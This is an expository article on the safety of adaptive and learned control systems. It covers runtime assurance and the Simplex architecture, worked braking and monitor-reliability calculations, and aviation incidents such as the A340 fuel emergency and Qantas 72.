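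The best-documented benefit so far is speed. Reich, Gerber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* that existing designs either keep warehouse robots away from people altogether or stop a robot whenever its path crosses a worst-case zone around a worker. Fraunhofer IESE, which developed an alternative with the Japanese company Hitachi, reports a predicted 20% cut in the robots' movement time where people and robots move in similar directions. This forecast is about efficiency and does not cover injuries.

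Schneider and colleagues describe the main goal of dynamic risk management as improving performance while still guaranteeing safety. A design can stay within its safety limit and still be riskier than the one it replaces. In the warehouse example, a robot that stops for everybody hardly ever hits anyone, while one that keeps moving has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting someone, so measurement increases speed but also raises risk. In the worn-brakes example, measurement lowers risk because the fixed design's assumption about stopping had become too optimistic and nobody had noticed.

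Constant caution may itself be unsafe. Schneider and colleagues say that overly cautious driving does not necessarily improve safety and may even reduce it. Rasmus Adler, also of Fraunhofer IESE, adds that worst-case methods work poorly when there are several risks at once, such as a pedestrian on the left and a cyclist on the right. Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Adler give accident figures to support these points.

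Even advocates of adaptive behaviour give the system a limited role. Trapp writes, "The system does not reason about risk, we reason about risk." Engineers decide in advance which rules lead to an acceptable risk, and the system follows them. Trapp expects safety to become harder to assure as engineers hand over more of that reasoning to the system. Schneider and colleagues keep a conventional last layer of defence beneath the adaptive ones. This last layer should rarely have to act, but it is responsible for safety.

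### Weighing benefit, cost and risk

An adaptation can itself be dangerous, so a system that adapts to improve safety should first compare the risks of its options. In *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi (2025) finds that most approaches choose the option with the greatest estimated benefit. Some also account for the one-off overhead of making the change, but few estimate risk.

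*An Architectural Viewpoint for Benefit-Cost-Risk-Aware Decision-Making in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Hezavehi and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighing the benefit, cost and risk of each adaptation before making it. Its example is a service that analyses readings from elderly patients' wearable devices, orders medication and calls for help in an emergency. The service can switch between outside providers, which differ in reliability, accuracy and privacy. The benefit of a switch is fewer failures and lower running costs, the cost is the effort of testing the new provider, and the risks are leaked data and wrong diagnoses. The system divides benefit by cost, weights both that ratio and the risk, then subtracts the weighted risk from the weighted ratio.

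| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 24.5 | 29.0 |
| Cost | 4 | 6 |
| Benefit divided by cost | 6.125 | 4.83 |
| Risk to privacy (1 to 5) | 1 | 2 |
| Risk to health (1 to 5) | 2 | 1 |
| Combined risk (20% privacy, 80% health) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Final score with equal weights | 2.16 | 1.81 |

The system chooses option A, which carries the greater risk to patients' health. On these numbers it would choose B only if risk had more than about 68% of the weight (the article puts the switch at 76%). A calculation that includes risk can therefore still rank the more dangerous option first, and the weights depend on human preference. Weyns and colleagues suggest ruling out any option above a risk threshold before combining the scores, since a very low risk of one kind can otherwise hide a very high risk of another. In a safety-critical system, that threshold would probably matter more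 than the weights.

To evaluate the method, 14 people with relevant training, half of them doctoral researchers, used it to design a decision component for a network of 15 wireless sensors in buildings. The risk was that jamming might interrupt the service. The participants completed 84% of the work on average and got 76% right, in just under four hours. Ten said they would use the method in a suitable project and four said maybe. One participant doubted that a whole number subtracted from a ratio could represent risk properly. The study tested whether designers can understand and apply the method. It had no comparison group working without it, and it did not examine whether the resulting systems would do less harm.

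### What researchers think about unforeseen change

Most researchers in the field believe that adaptation can go beyond what designers foresaw. *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues, 2020) gives details of the survey in which 36 of 51 respondents (71%) rejected the statement that adaptive systems can deal only with anticipated changes. Of the comments explaining why, 23 proposed ways to handle unanticipated changes, such as learning during operation. Six said that it depends on the kind or extent of the change. Seven treated it as a matter of principle, and one of these said that the field had not yet fully reached the goal.

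This is reasonable evidence that specialists know of techniques worth trying, but weak evidence about risk. The organisers recruited 37 of the respondents at conferences and a seminar on adaptive systems and invited the other 14 as experts, so nearly everyone had a professional stake in the answer. Agreement also varied, from 86% among people connected with one conference series to 60% among the rest. Most importantly, the statement concerned whether a system can deal with unforeseen change at all, and a system that copes with most surprises might still injure more people than a fixed one.

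### Can a monitor recognise what nobody foresaw?

A monitor can detect an effect without identifying its cause. This counters the dissenters' main objection, that a system cannot monitor for something nobody thought of. One respondent gave the example of a robot that can no longer turn right, where detecting the change may be enough even if the root cause is unknown. Similarly, weakened insulin, a blocked tube and an infection can all leave glucose high after a dose that should have lowered it. A designer who had thought of none of these causes could still write the check, because it requires only a model of what normally happens.

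In a related point about guarantees, Bellman and colleagues say that designers who cannot list every situation can still list the critical failures, the things the system must never do. They can also specify how the system protects itself and which essential functions it must keep running. For a pump, the list of dangerous outcomes is far shorter than the list of their possible causes.

Adaptive behaviour can lower risk only if the condition it should respond to has an unusual effect on something the device measures. A glucose sensor stuck at a normal value, for example, produces readings that don't look unusual. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data, notes that one method performs poorly when an unknown kind of object looks similar to a known kind. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates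 a monitor for a car's perception system, but assumes that a separate monitor already detects when the car leaves its operating envelope, so the evaluation doesn't test that detection, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Detection also has to come in time, since an alarm is ineffective once it is too late to intervene safely (*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, 2026). The system can also misinterpret a mismatch that the monitor detects, as happened in the learning pump with the drifting sensor. Six of the researchers in the survey held that a system is aware of an unforeseen change only when it has identified the cause, while five thought the symptoms were enough. Symptoms are usually enough for sounding an alarm but often not for changing a dose.

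Dynamic risk management mostly deals with uncertainty about which foreseen conditions apply, a milder problem than conditions nobody foresaw. In the conditional certificates that Schneider and colleagues describe, engineers list possible variants of the surroundings in advance, and the machine determines which one applies. It can detect that the road is wet because engineers included wet roads in the list. For inputs outside the list, Schneider and colleagues are investigating statistical comparisons with the training data, in which a large difference indicates high uncertainty. They warn that uncertainty estimates are often so high that the machine would take precautions too frequently.

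### Where the conditions are known

Bellman and colleagues concede that a complete purpose-built system "will always be better than a generic adaptive one", at least if design effort is unlimited. The inequality implies the same for a device that never meets unforeseen conditions, because *u* is then zero and the monitoring layer can only add harm. A household water heater comes close to this case. Its designers know the range of water pressures and temperatures, and it is easy to put into a safe state, so a cut-off at a fixed temperature is hard to improve on.

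The concession is limited because even a purpose-built system with a rule for every condition has to detect which condition it is in. A car with separate braking distances for dry, wet and snowy roads could count as either a thorough fixed design or an adaptive one. The two sides differ in how much of the response designers work out beforehand, and doing so is better for conditions they know well. Bellman and colleagues doubt that designers can do this for every condition, and they expect the attempt to produce a growing number of complicated, specialised systems that may interact with one another. A complete list of conditions can also become incomplete after certification, for example when somebody finds a new way to attack a pacemaker.

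## The view that the limits placed on adaptation decide

After major surgery, some patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button on an infusion pump. The drug may be morphine, which can be lethal in excess, and nobody can verify in advance how a patient in pain will use the button. The pump can still be safe if it blocks any dose above a limit the patient cannot change. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the patient as an example of an unverifiable component in a system that engineers must still certify.

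Supporters of this view accept that nobody can predict everything adaptive software will do. They allow it to work as long as a simple, verified part can always overrule it. Whether the adaptation raises risk then depends mostly on that simple part.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a faster, more complicated one. They can let the fast program rearrange the items but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering any. A simple check then tests whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct however bad the fast program is.

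Physical machines are harder to check, because there is often no simple way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture, best known from the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, instead checks whether the machine could still be brought back to safety after carrying out the command. It has a main controller that may be complex or adaptive, a simple and verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them.

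The decision module relies on the recoverable region, which Yang, Islam and colleagues define in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* as the set of states from which the fallback guarantees recovery and keeps the machine safe from then on. This region is smaller than the set of states that are currently safe. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall two metres away is still undamaged, but braking cannot prevent the crash. For an insulin pump whose fallback is to suspend delivery, the state has to include insulin already in the body that has not yet acted, because suspension cannot remove it.

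At each time step, the decision module does the following:

1. It reads the current state of the machine.
2. It predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce by the next step.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, it carries out the command, even if the command looks odd.
4. If not, it switches to the fallback, which can still succeed because the machine has not yet left the region.

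A machine that starts inside the region stays there, because each step either follows a command that keeps it inside or uses the fallback, which also keeps it inside. The proof holds for any main controller, including a neural network, a program under attack or a person.

It does assume a good deal about everything else. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) states the assumptions for one recent version. The check must never approve an unsafe command, the fallback must have a safe action available everywhere in the region, and the machine must start in that region. Conditions must also stay within those for which the engineers proved these properties, so the operating envelope matters here too. The fallback takes over needlessly if engineers make the region too small, and too late if they make it too large. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction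 of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of this region as the main constraint on safe switching.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight control programs. The normal one gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of use. While the normal program is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

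Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for designs in which a verified part monitors and constrains an unverified one during operation. Many of these designs also return control to the unverified part after intervening. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the decision module switches back to the main controller once the system is safe and stable.

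### A braking example

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its main controller is a learned program, and its fallback is to brake as hard as possible, which takes effect after a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², the distance it needs is

20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 metres.

At this speed, the edge of the recoverable region is 39.3 metres from the obstacle, and the fallback must trigger there at the latest.

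The road surface can move that edge. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet ones and 0.2 to 0.4 for icy ones. Multiplying these by gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s², gives the hardest possible braking, about 7 to 9 m/s² on a dry road and 2 to 4 m/s² on ice. A trigger designed for 6 m/s² therefore suits dry roads and wet roads with better grip.

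On an icy road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 6 + 66.7 = 72.7 metres. If the fallback still triggers at 39.3 metres, the car has 33.3 metres left when the brakes take effect. Its speed at the obstacle is then

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3) = √200 ≈ 14 m/s,

or about 51 km/h. The decision module and the brakes have both worked as designed.

A trigger that adapts to measured grip can prevent this crash by braking earlier, at 72.7 metres, but it can cause a crash if it overestimates the grip. When the trigger is set for a deceleration *a* and the road allows only *b*, the impact speed in m/s is 20 × √(1 − *b*/*a*). Because of the square root, even small errors matter. If the trigger is set for 3.3 m/s² on a road that allows 3, a 10% overestimate, the car hits the obstacle at 6 m/s.

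| Braking the trigger assumes | Braking the road allows | Trigger distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 39.3 m | Stops just in time |
| 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 39.3 m | Impact at 14 m/s |
| 3.3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 66.6 m | Impact at 6 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 72.7 m | Stops just in time |
| 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 72.7 m | Stops with 33.3 m to spare |

A designer could avoid measuring grip by always assuming 3 m/s². The car would stop in time on both roads, but the fallback would intervene far more often. Suppose the main controller plans to brake at 4 m/s² on a dry road, starting 52 metres from a queue of traffic and stopping two metres behind it. With the trigger set for 6 m/s², the fallback would never intervene. With it set for 3 m/s², the fallback would take over at every queue, 72.7 metres away, before the main controller had begun to brake.

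The same sensor and formula can therefore lower or raise risk, depending on which fixed rule adaptation replaces and which way it can move the trigger. If the trigger distance starts at 39.3 metres and measurements can only lengthen it, a bad measurement can cause needless braking, which can be dangerous if another car is close behind, but it cannot make the car brake later than the fixed rule would have. If the distance starts at 72.7 metres and measurements can shorten it, adaptation reduces needless braking, but a bad measurement can cause a crash that the fixed rule would have prevented.

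The car also has to detect the obstacle in time. Bansal and colleagues build on a laser-based obstacle detector whose guaranteed detection range depends on the obstacle's height. That range limits how fast the car can travel and still be guaranteed to stop in time. If the guaranteed range for some obstacle is 60 metres, the car in the example can travel at 20 m/s on the better road but has to slow to about 18 m/s on the icy one.

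### Tests on an aircraft and a car

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The system, called Guardrails, flew five times in September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Its fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. During flight, the software simulated this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculated how close the aircraft would come to any limit, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of a permitted area.

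Guardrails mixes the pilot's commands with those of the fallback instead of switching abruptly. If *λ* is the fallback's share of control, then

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command.

The fallback's share, *λ*, is close to 0 when the aircraft has plenty of margin and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable region. For example, suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a boundary at 20 degrees per second and the fallback commands 10 degrees per second the other way. The aircraft rolls towards the boundary at 5 degrees per second when *λ* is 0.5, and away from it at 7 degrees per second when *λ* is 0.9.

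The pilots tried to break the limits, and Guardrails completed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and out of a forbidden area in others. The software limited its own commands to 4 g, but measured acceleration exceeded that limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the software's model. The formal guarantee applies to that model, which treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind.

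During some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air. This illustrates a general weakness of the third view, since a verified limit protects only against the hazards its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar criticism of safety filters for cars, which may prevent collisions without checking whether the car can still finish its journey. In an insulin pump, a perfect limit on overdoses would not prevent doses that are too small.

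Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) report the closest real test to the braking example in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. They fitted a full-size electric car with a filter that takes the road's grip as an input and adjusts the recoverable region to match. On a closed, dry track, a professional driver tried to steer the car out of a marked corridor at up to 20.8 m/s. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time and kept the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session. The requirement did not cover the wheels or bodywork.

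The track's friction coefficient was 0.92. The filter also worked when the researchers told it that the value was 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00. They tested larger errors only in simulation:

| Real grip | Grip the filter assumed | Simulated runs that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Another filter, designed only for a grip of 0.92, failed in every simulated run at grips of 0.4 and 0.6. The adaptive filter had no failures at any grip tested, from 0.4 to 2.0, when it received the correct value.

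In these results, as in the braking example, adapting to grip prevented failures on slippery roads and overestimating grip caused them. But the results also show that underestimating grip is not always safe. In the braking example it only makes the car stop early, but a filter that also steers can send the car out of the corridor if the tyres grip better than estimated. A designer therefore cannot always make an adaptive limit safe by letting it move only in the cautious direction.

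The tests do not show how well a car could measure grip for itself, because the researchers supplied the value. The filter is also a neural network, which Sahin and colleagues describe as uncertified. It limits the driver, but it is not the simple, verified part that Simplex requires.

Without a proven recoverable region, the same arrangement can still reduce harm, but it loses the guarantee. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a monitor and a rule-based fallback to three learned driving systems in simulation. The fallback takes over when enough recent checks have found a hazard and returns control after an unbroken run of clear checks. The researchers tuned these thresholds on sample data. ARGUS prevented 64% of traffic violations.

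### Does isolation remove the risk?

Bellman and colleagues make a stronger claim about machines that run tasks of different importance on the same hardware, as many do. They suggest that adaptive software can explore freely in the less important tasks while remaining restricted in critical ones. If the design isolates them properly, the critical tasks keep the guarantees of a conventional system, so self-awareness "does not introduce an additional risk for them".

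In an insulin pump, one program might calculate and deliver doses while another searches the wearer's history for unusual patterns. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into several virtual ones, could stop the second program from changing the first one's memory. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* uses this kind of technology to run an autopilot's ordinary software separately from a secure control environment.

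The claim is almost true by definition, because an adaptive program that cannot affect the dosing program cannot make it more dangerous. In practice, the two programs usually share many other resources even if their memory is separate. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) holds that the safety case for a Simplex system must analyse shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

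Some of these limits matter because the adaptive program can use up resources that the critical one needs. If the pattern-searching program drains the pump's battery, the doses stop as well. If it keeps the processor busy, the dosing program may run late. Sha therefore requires proof that the simple part runs on time and that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt it. Sha also suggests putting the simple part directly into a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. Bellman and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of isolation in their example of a many-core processor, listing the "inability to isolate side-effects" of control decisions among the obstacles to predictable behaviour.

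Even with separate memory, other shared parts, such as the glucose sensor, can lead to a common-cause failure. Running two copies of the same program does not help either, since both contain the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026) reports that nuclear industry experience with digital control points to such systematic software faults as the main common-cause concern, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

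The programs may also share the parts that act on the world, such as an automated car's single set of brakes. If the main controller brakes hard all the way down a mountain, the brakes may overheat and give the fallback less stopping power than its designers assumed. This shrinks the recoverable region even though the fallback's software is unchanged. A decision module can allow for this only if the state it checks includes brake temperature.

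Isolation also ends if the critical part uses information from the adaptive part. Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards prohibit this for unverifiable machine learning, because it gives faults a new path into the safety layer. They propose an exception for information that does not depend on the function being checked. For example, a simple obstacle detector could use lane markings found by a neural network, because finding lanes does not depend on the network's detection of obstacles. This could reduce needless stops, a serious drawback of their earlier design. But both functions may use the same sensor data, so a faulty sensor could still cause errors in both.

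Strict isolation also removes much of the possible benefit. If the pattern-searching program cannot affect the pump's dosing, it can only warn the wearer, which is enough for the alarm layer that Bellman and colleagues sketch. To let the program suspend insulin while the wearer is asleep, the designers have to open a path between it and the critical task. They can restrict that path, for instance by limiting each suspension to an hour, but the pump's safety then depends on whether an hour is a suitable limit.

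### When the fallback stops working

The third view depends on a fallback that stays safe in the conditions that make it necessary. On ice, a fallback that only brakes may fail even if it triggers as soon as the car detects the lower grip. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car that detects a patch of black ice, with obstacles on it, only when it reaches the ice. At 10 m/s, four existing types of safety filter failed in 62% to 78% of trials when braking was their only fallback. Every filter also failed in some trials when the fallback was always to change lanes to the left, and in some when it was always to change lanes to the right.

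Kim and colleagues' own filter simulates four options several seconds ahead: braking, moving left, moving right and continuing as planned. It had no failures in 100 trials. How the filter chose between options mattered as well as how many it had. A version that preferred the smallest immediate change to the car's course failed in 34% of trials, and it tended to delay until too few ways out were left.

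The extra flexibility weakens the safety guarantee. In the original Simplex design, the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. In the black-ice test, the filter checks only that an option is safe for the next three seconds, based on the car's information about obstacles and grip. Kim and colleagues can prove lasting safety if each option leads to a state where the car can stay safe, but they note that such states are hard to establish when conditions change.

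Damage to the machine raises the same problem. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex was designed to handle software faults in a machine whose physical behaviour is known. If a wheel is damaged, the machine responds differently, and the recoverable region engineers calculated may be wrong. The decision module could then approve a command from which the machine cannot recover.

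Their solution adds a second trigger. A monitor estimates how far the machine's movements differ from those its model predicts, and the system switches to the fallback if the difference becomes too large. The fallback can also adapt to compensate for the damage. Engineers need to know in advance how large a failure's effects can be and how quickly one failure can follow another, but not which failure will occur. The proof also assumes that the sensors and actuators keep working, so it does not cover a car whose brakes have failed.

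## Does the monitor judge the situation correctly?

A fallback helps only if the monitor neither misses failures nor triggers the fallback needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, combine both errors in a formula that gives an upper limit on the risk of a system with a monitor. They had aircraft in mind, where a complex component, such as the fuel-management computers, can run alongside a much simpler monitor that only raises an alarm.

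### A limit on the risk of a monitored system

Call the working part A and the monitor B. The number 1 marks missed failures (Type 1), and the number 2 marks unneeded interventions (Type 2). The limit is

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + FA × PB1) + c₂ × (M₂ + FB2 × PB2)

The terms have these meanings:

- **c₁ and c₂** are the worst-case costs of one missed failure and one unneeded intervention, on a common scale.
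- **FA** is the number of times per hour that the working part fails dangerously.
- **PB1** is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it miss a failure.
- **PB2** is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it intervene needlessly.
- **FB2** is the number of needless interventions per hour if the monitor does contain such a fault.
- **M₁ and M₂** are the hourly rates of missed failures and unneeded interventions that come from anything the two parts share, such as a sensor. FA leaves out the failures that M₁ already includes.

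Without a monitor, no dangerous failure is caught and there are no needless interventions, so the risk is c₁ × (M₁ + FA). Adding the monitor reduces FA to FA × PB1 but adds the c₂ term.

### Why the formula multiplies a rate by a probability of imperfection

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the working part and the monitor is an unsafe way to estimate how often both fail together. Experiments in the 1980s showed that programs written separately for the same task tend to fail in the same difficult situations. Suppose that one flight in ten meets ice, and that each part independently fails on one icy flight in 100 and never otherwise. Each part then fails on one flight in 1,000 overall. Multiplication predicts that both fail together on one flight in a million, but they actually do so on one in 100,000, ten times as often.

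The way around this came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of software, so assessors required only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults. For such a part, assessors can ask whether it has any faults instead of how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby call a part with no dangerous faults "perfect", meaning it will never fail however long it runs.

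For a monitored system, the argument has four steps:

1. A missed failure happens only if the working part fails and the monitor does not react.
2. A perfect monitor always reacts, so a monitor that misses a failure must be imperfect.
3. The calculation assumes the worst, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. The chance of a missed failure in a given hour is then at most the chance that the working part fails in that hour and the monitor is imperfect.
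4. The monitor either has a fault or does not, and this stays the same from hour to hour. Learning that it has one tells nobody whether the working part will fail in the next hour. The two chances are therefore independent, and multiplying them gives FA × PB1.

The unneeded interventions follow in the same way. Only an imperfect monitor intervenes needlessly, so the rate is at most FB2 × PB2.

A particular monitor either has a fault or doesn't, but its probability of imperfection can be pictured as a proportion of many similar monitors. If equally skilled teams built 1,000 monitors for the same job, using the same methods and checks, a PB1 of 0.001 would mean that about one of them contained a fault that could make it miss a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for simple software with strong evidence behind it, such as a mathematical proof that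 it meets its specification. A single failure in the final tests invalidates a claim to such a value.

Assessors can only estimate the true values, and their estimates may be linked. If the working part fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should also lose some confidence in a monitor that relies on the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the link is weak when the monitor is very simple and has a different purpose from the working part. They include the effects of shared equipment in M₁ and M₂.

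Later work relaxed these assumptions for systems like Sizewell's, in which either part can trigger a shutdown. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that does not need independent estimates. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the complex part fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple part has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the whole system fails less than once in 100 million demands. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) then replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that a whole fleet would probably never see a failure. A simple part with one extremely obscure fault can therefore still count as quasi-perfect.

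### A worked example

Take illustrative values per hour of FA = 10⁻⁵, M₁ = M₂ = 10⁻⁷ and FB2 = 10⁻³, with PB1 and PB2 both 10⁻³. The missed-failure rate falls from 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ without the monitor to at most 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ with it. Unneeded interventions occur at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The numbers are easier to compare over a million hours of use:

| Over a million hours | No monitor | Monitor, PB2 = 0.001 | Monitor, PB2 = 0.1 |
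|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures, at most | 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Unneeded interventions, at most | 0 | 1.1 | 100.1 |
| The monitor lowers risk if c₂/c₁ is below | – | 9.1 | 0.1 |

With the better monitor, the operator avoids about ten missed failures in exchange for about one unneeded intervention. This is worthwhile unless an unneeded intervention does more than about nine times as much harm as a missed failure, which would be unusual. If the probability of a fault that causes needless interventions rises to 0.1, an unneeded intervention has to do less than about a tenth as much harm as a missed failure. Because the formula gives a limit and not a prediction, a monitor above these ratios might still lower risk, but the formula can't show that it does.

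A fault that makes the monitor miss failures matters only when the working part fails, which is rare, whereas a fault that makes it intervene needlessly can act at any time. Even if PB1 rose to 0.1, missed failures would increase from 0.11 to 1.1 in a million hours, still only about a ninth of the number without a monitor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask for only a modest claim on missed failures, such as PB1 = 0.001. For needless interventions, they suggest that PB2 may have to be as low as one in a million, unless the response does little harm or thorough testing shows that FB2 is small.

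Shared equipment limits how far missed failures can fall. Of the 0.11 that remain, 0.10 come from M₁, so even a perfect monitor would barely improve the result. The formula also counts no harm from a correct intervention. That holds only if some other part can safely take over the lost function, which depends on the choice of response.

### The A340 fuel emergency

On 8 February 2005 a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 was in Dutch airspace, about 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London, when one of its four engines lost power. A few minutes later a second began to lose power. The pilots opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies, and the second engine recovered. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but much of it was in the wrong tanks. It landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

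*Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007), the official British investigation report, traced the problem to two computers that move fuel between the tanks. Each computer rates its own health, and the one with the higher rating takes control. About three hours after take-off, the computer in control apparently lost the outputs it used to operate pumps and valves and to send warnings. It stayed in control, probably because the other computer had an even lower rating. Over the next seven hours or so, the pilots received none of the five fuel warnings they should have received.

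A separate back-up device also measured the fuel and could raise a low-level warning. The warning system's software discarded the device's signal unless both fuel computers had failed. One of them was still sending data, so the warning was not given. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the rule may have been meant to avoid false alarms by giving priority to the fuel computers, which had more sensor data than the back-up device.

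Frequent false alarms had affected people's behaviour too. According to Barnett, crews could expect a fault message from a fuel computer on half of their flights, because two clocks inside it tended to drift apart. Crews usually cleared the message with a reset, and maintenance staff largely ignored it. The crew of this flight had reset both computers before leaving Hong Kong. After the transfers stopped, they looked at the fuel display six times, for about 12 seconds at most, but no procedure required them to check how much fuel was in each tank.

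In the formula, this failure belongs in M₁. The same mistaken test of a computer's health disabled both the fuel transfers and the back-up warning, so programming the back-up device perfectly would not have helped. Barnett recommended that the device's signal should always trigger a warning. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should test conditions taken directly from the safety case, in this instance that the fuel is properly distributed among the tanks. The distribution was already wrong nearly eight hours before the engine lost power, while the back-up device would have reacted only when the tank was almost empty.

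### Flight 903: a correct check of the wrong thing

On 12 May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 slowed to about 170 knots near West Palm Beach, Florida, while its pilots believed the automatic throttle was holding it at 210. The stall warning activated, and the aircraft rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger suffered serious injuries.

During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds, leaving the pilots with only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains the cause in its *Safety Recommendation* (1998). The display computers reset and tested themselves if the aircraft's roll angle appeared to change by more than 40 degrees per second, because a reading like that normally meant bad data. This time the aircraft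 really was rolling that fast. The NTSB recommended changing the software to prevent resets during an upset.

The monitor did exactly what its specification required. Littlewood and Rushby use the case to separate the quality of a monitor from the quality of the condition it checks. Software can be perfect at detecting roll rates above 40 degrees per second, but a high roll rate is an imperfect sign of bad data, and how good a sign it is varies from one situation to another. They leave this problem to the safety case instead of putting it in the formula, but two extra terms show how much it can matter. Let *q* be the fraction of dangerous failures that do not produce the condition the monitor checks, and let *r* be the number of times per hour that the condition occurs when nothing is wrong with the working part. The limit becomes

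risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + FA × (PB1 + *q*)) + c₂ × (M₂ + FB2 × PB2 + *r*)

Suppose that *q* is 0.05, *r* is 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 hours, and the other values are the same as in the first version of the example. Over a million hours there are up to 0.61 missed failures and 11.1 unneeded interventions. The monitor's software is as good as before, but for the monitor to lower risk, an unneeded intervention must now do less than about 0.85 times as much harm as a missed failure, down from nine times. Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 degrees per second would lower *r* and might increase *q*, a trade-off that doctors have tested in a trial of implanted defibrillators.

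The false alarm on Flight 903 was also unusually serious. An aircraft seldom rolls that fast unless it is in trouble, so the alarm was likely to come when the pilots most needed their displays. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably unsuitable there, and suggest alternatives such as adding check digits to the data so that the displays can detect corruption directly.

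### False sensor data on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. According to flight recorder data reported by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

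The flight control computers were reacting to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings can stall, and lowering the nose reduces it. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the computers compared readings from the three units that measured the angle. When either of the first two units disagreed sharply with the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt well with isolated errors. On this flight, however, one unit sent repeated false spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could use the false value.

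The data check missed a faulty unit, and this monitoring error led to a second one, an unneeded intervention by the flight control system. The unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, then sent the result as valid data. Its self-tests did not help because its makers had not designed any of them to detect this problem.

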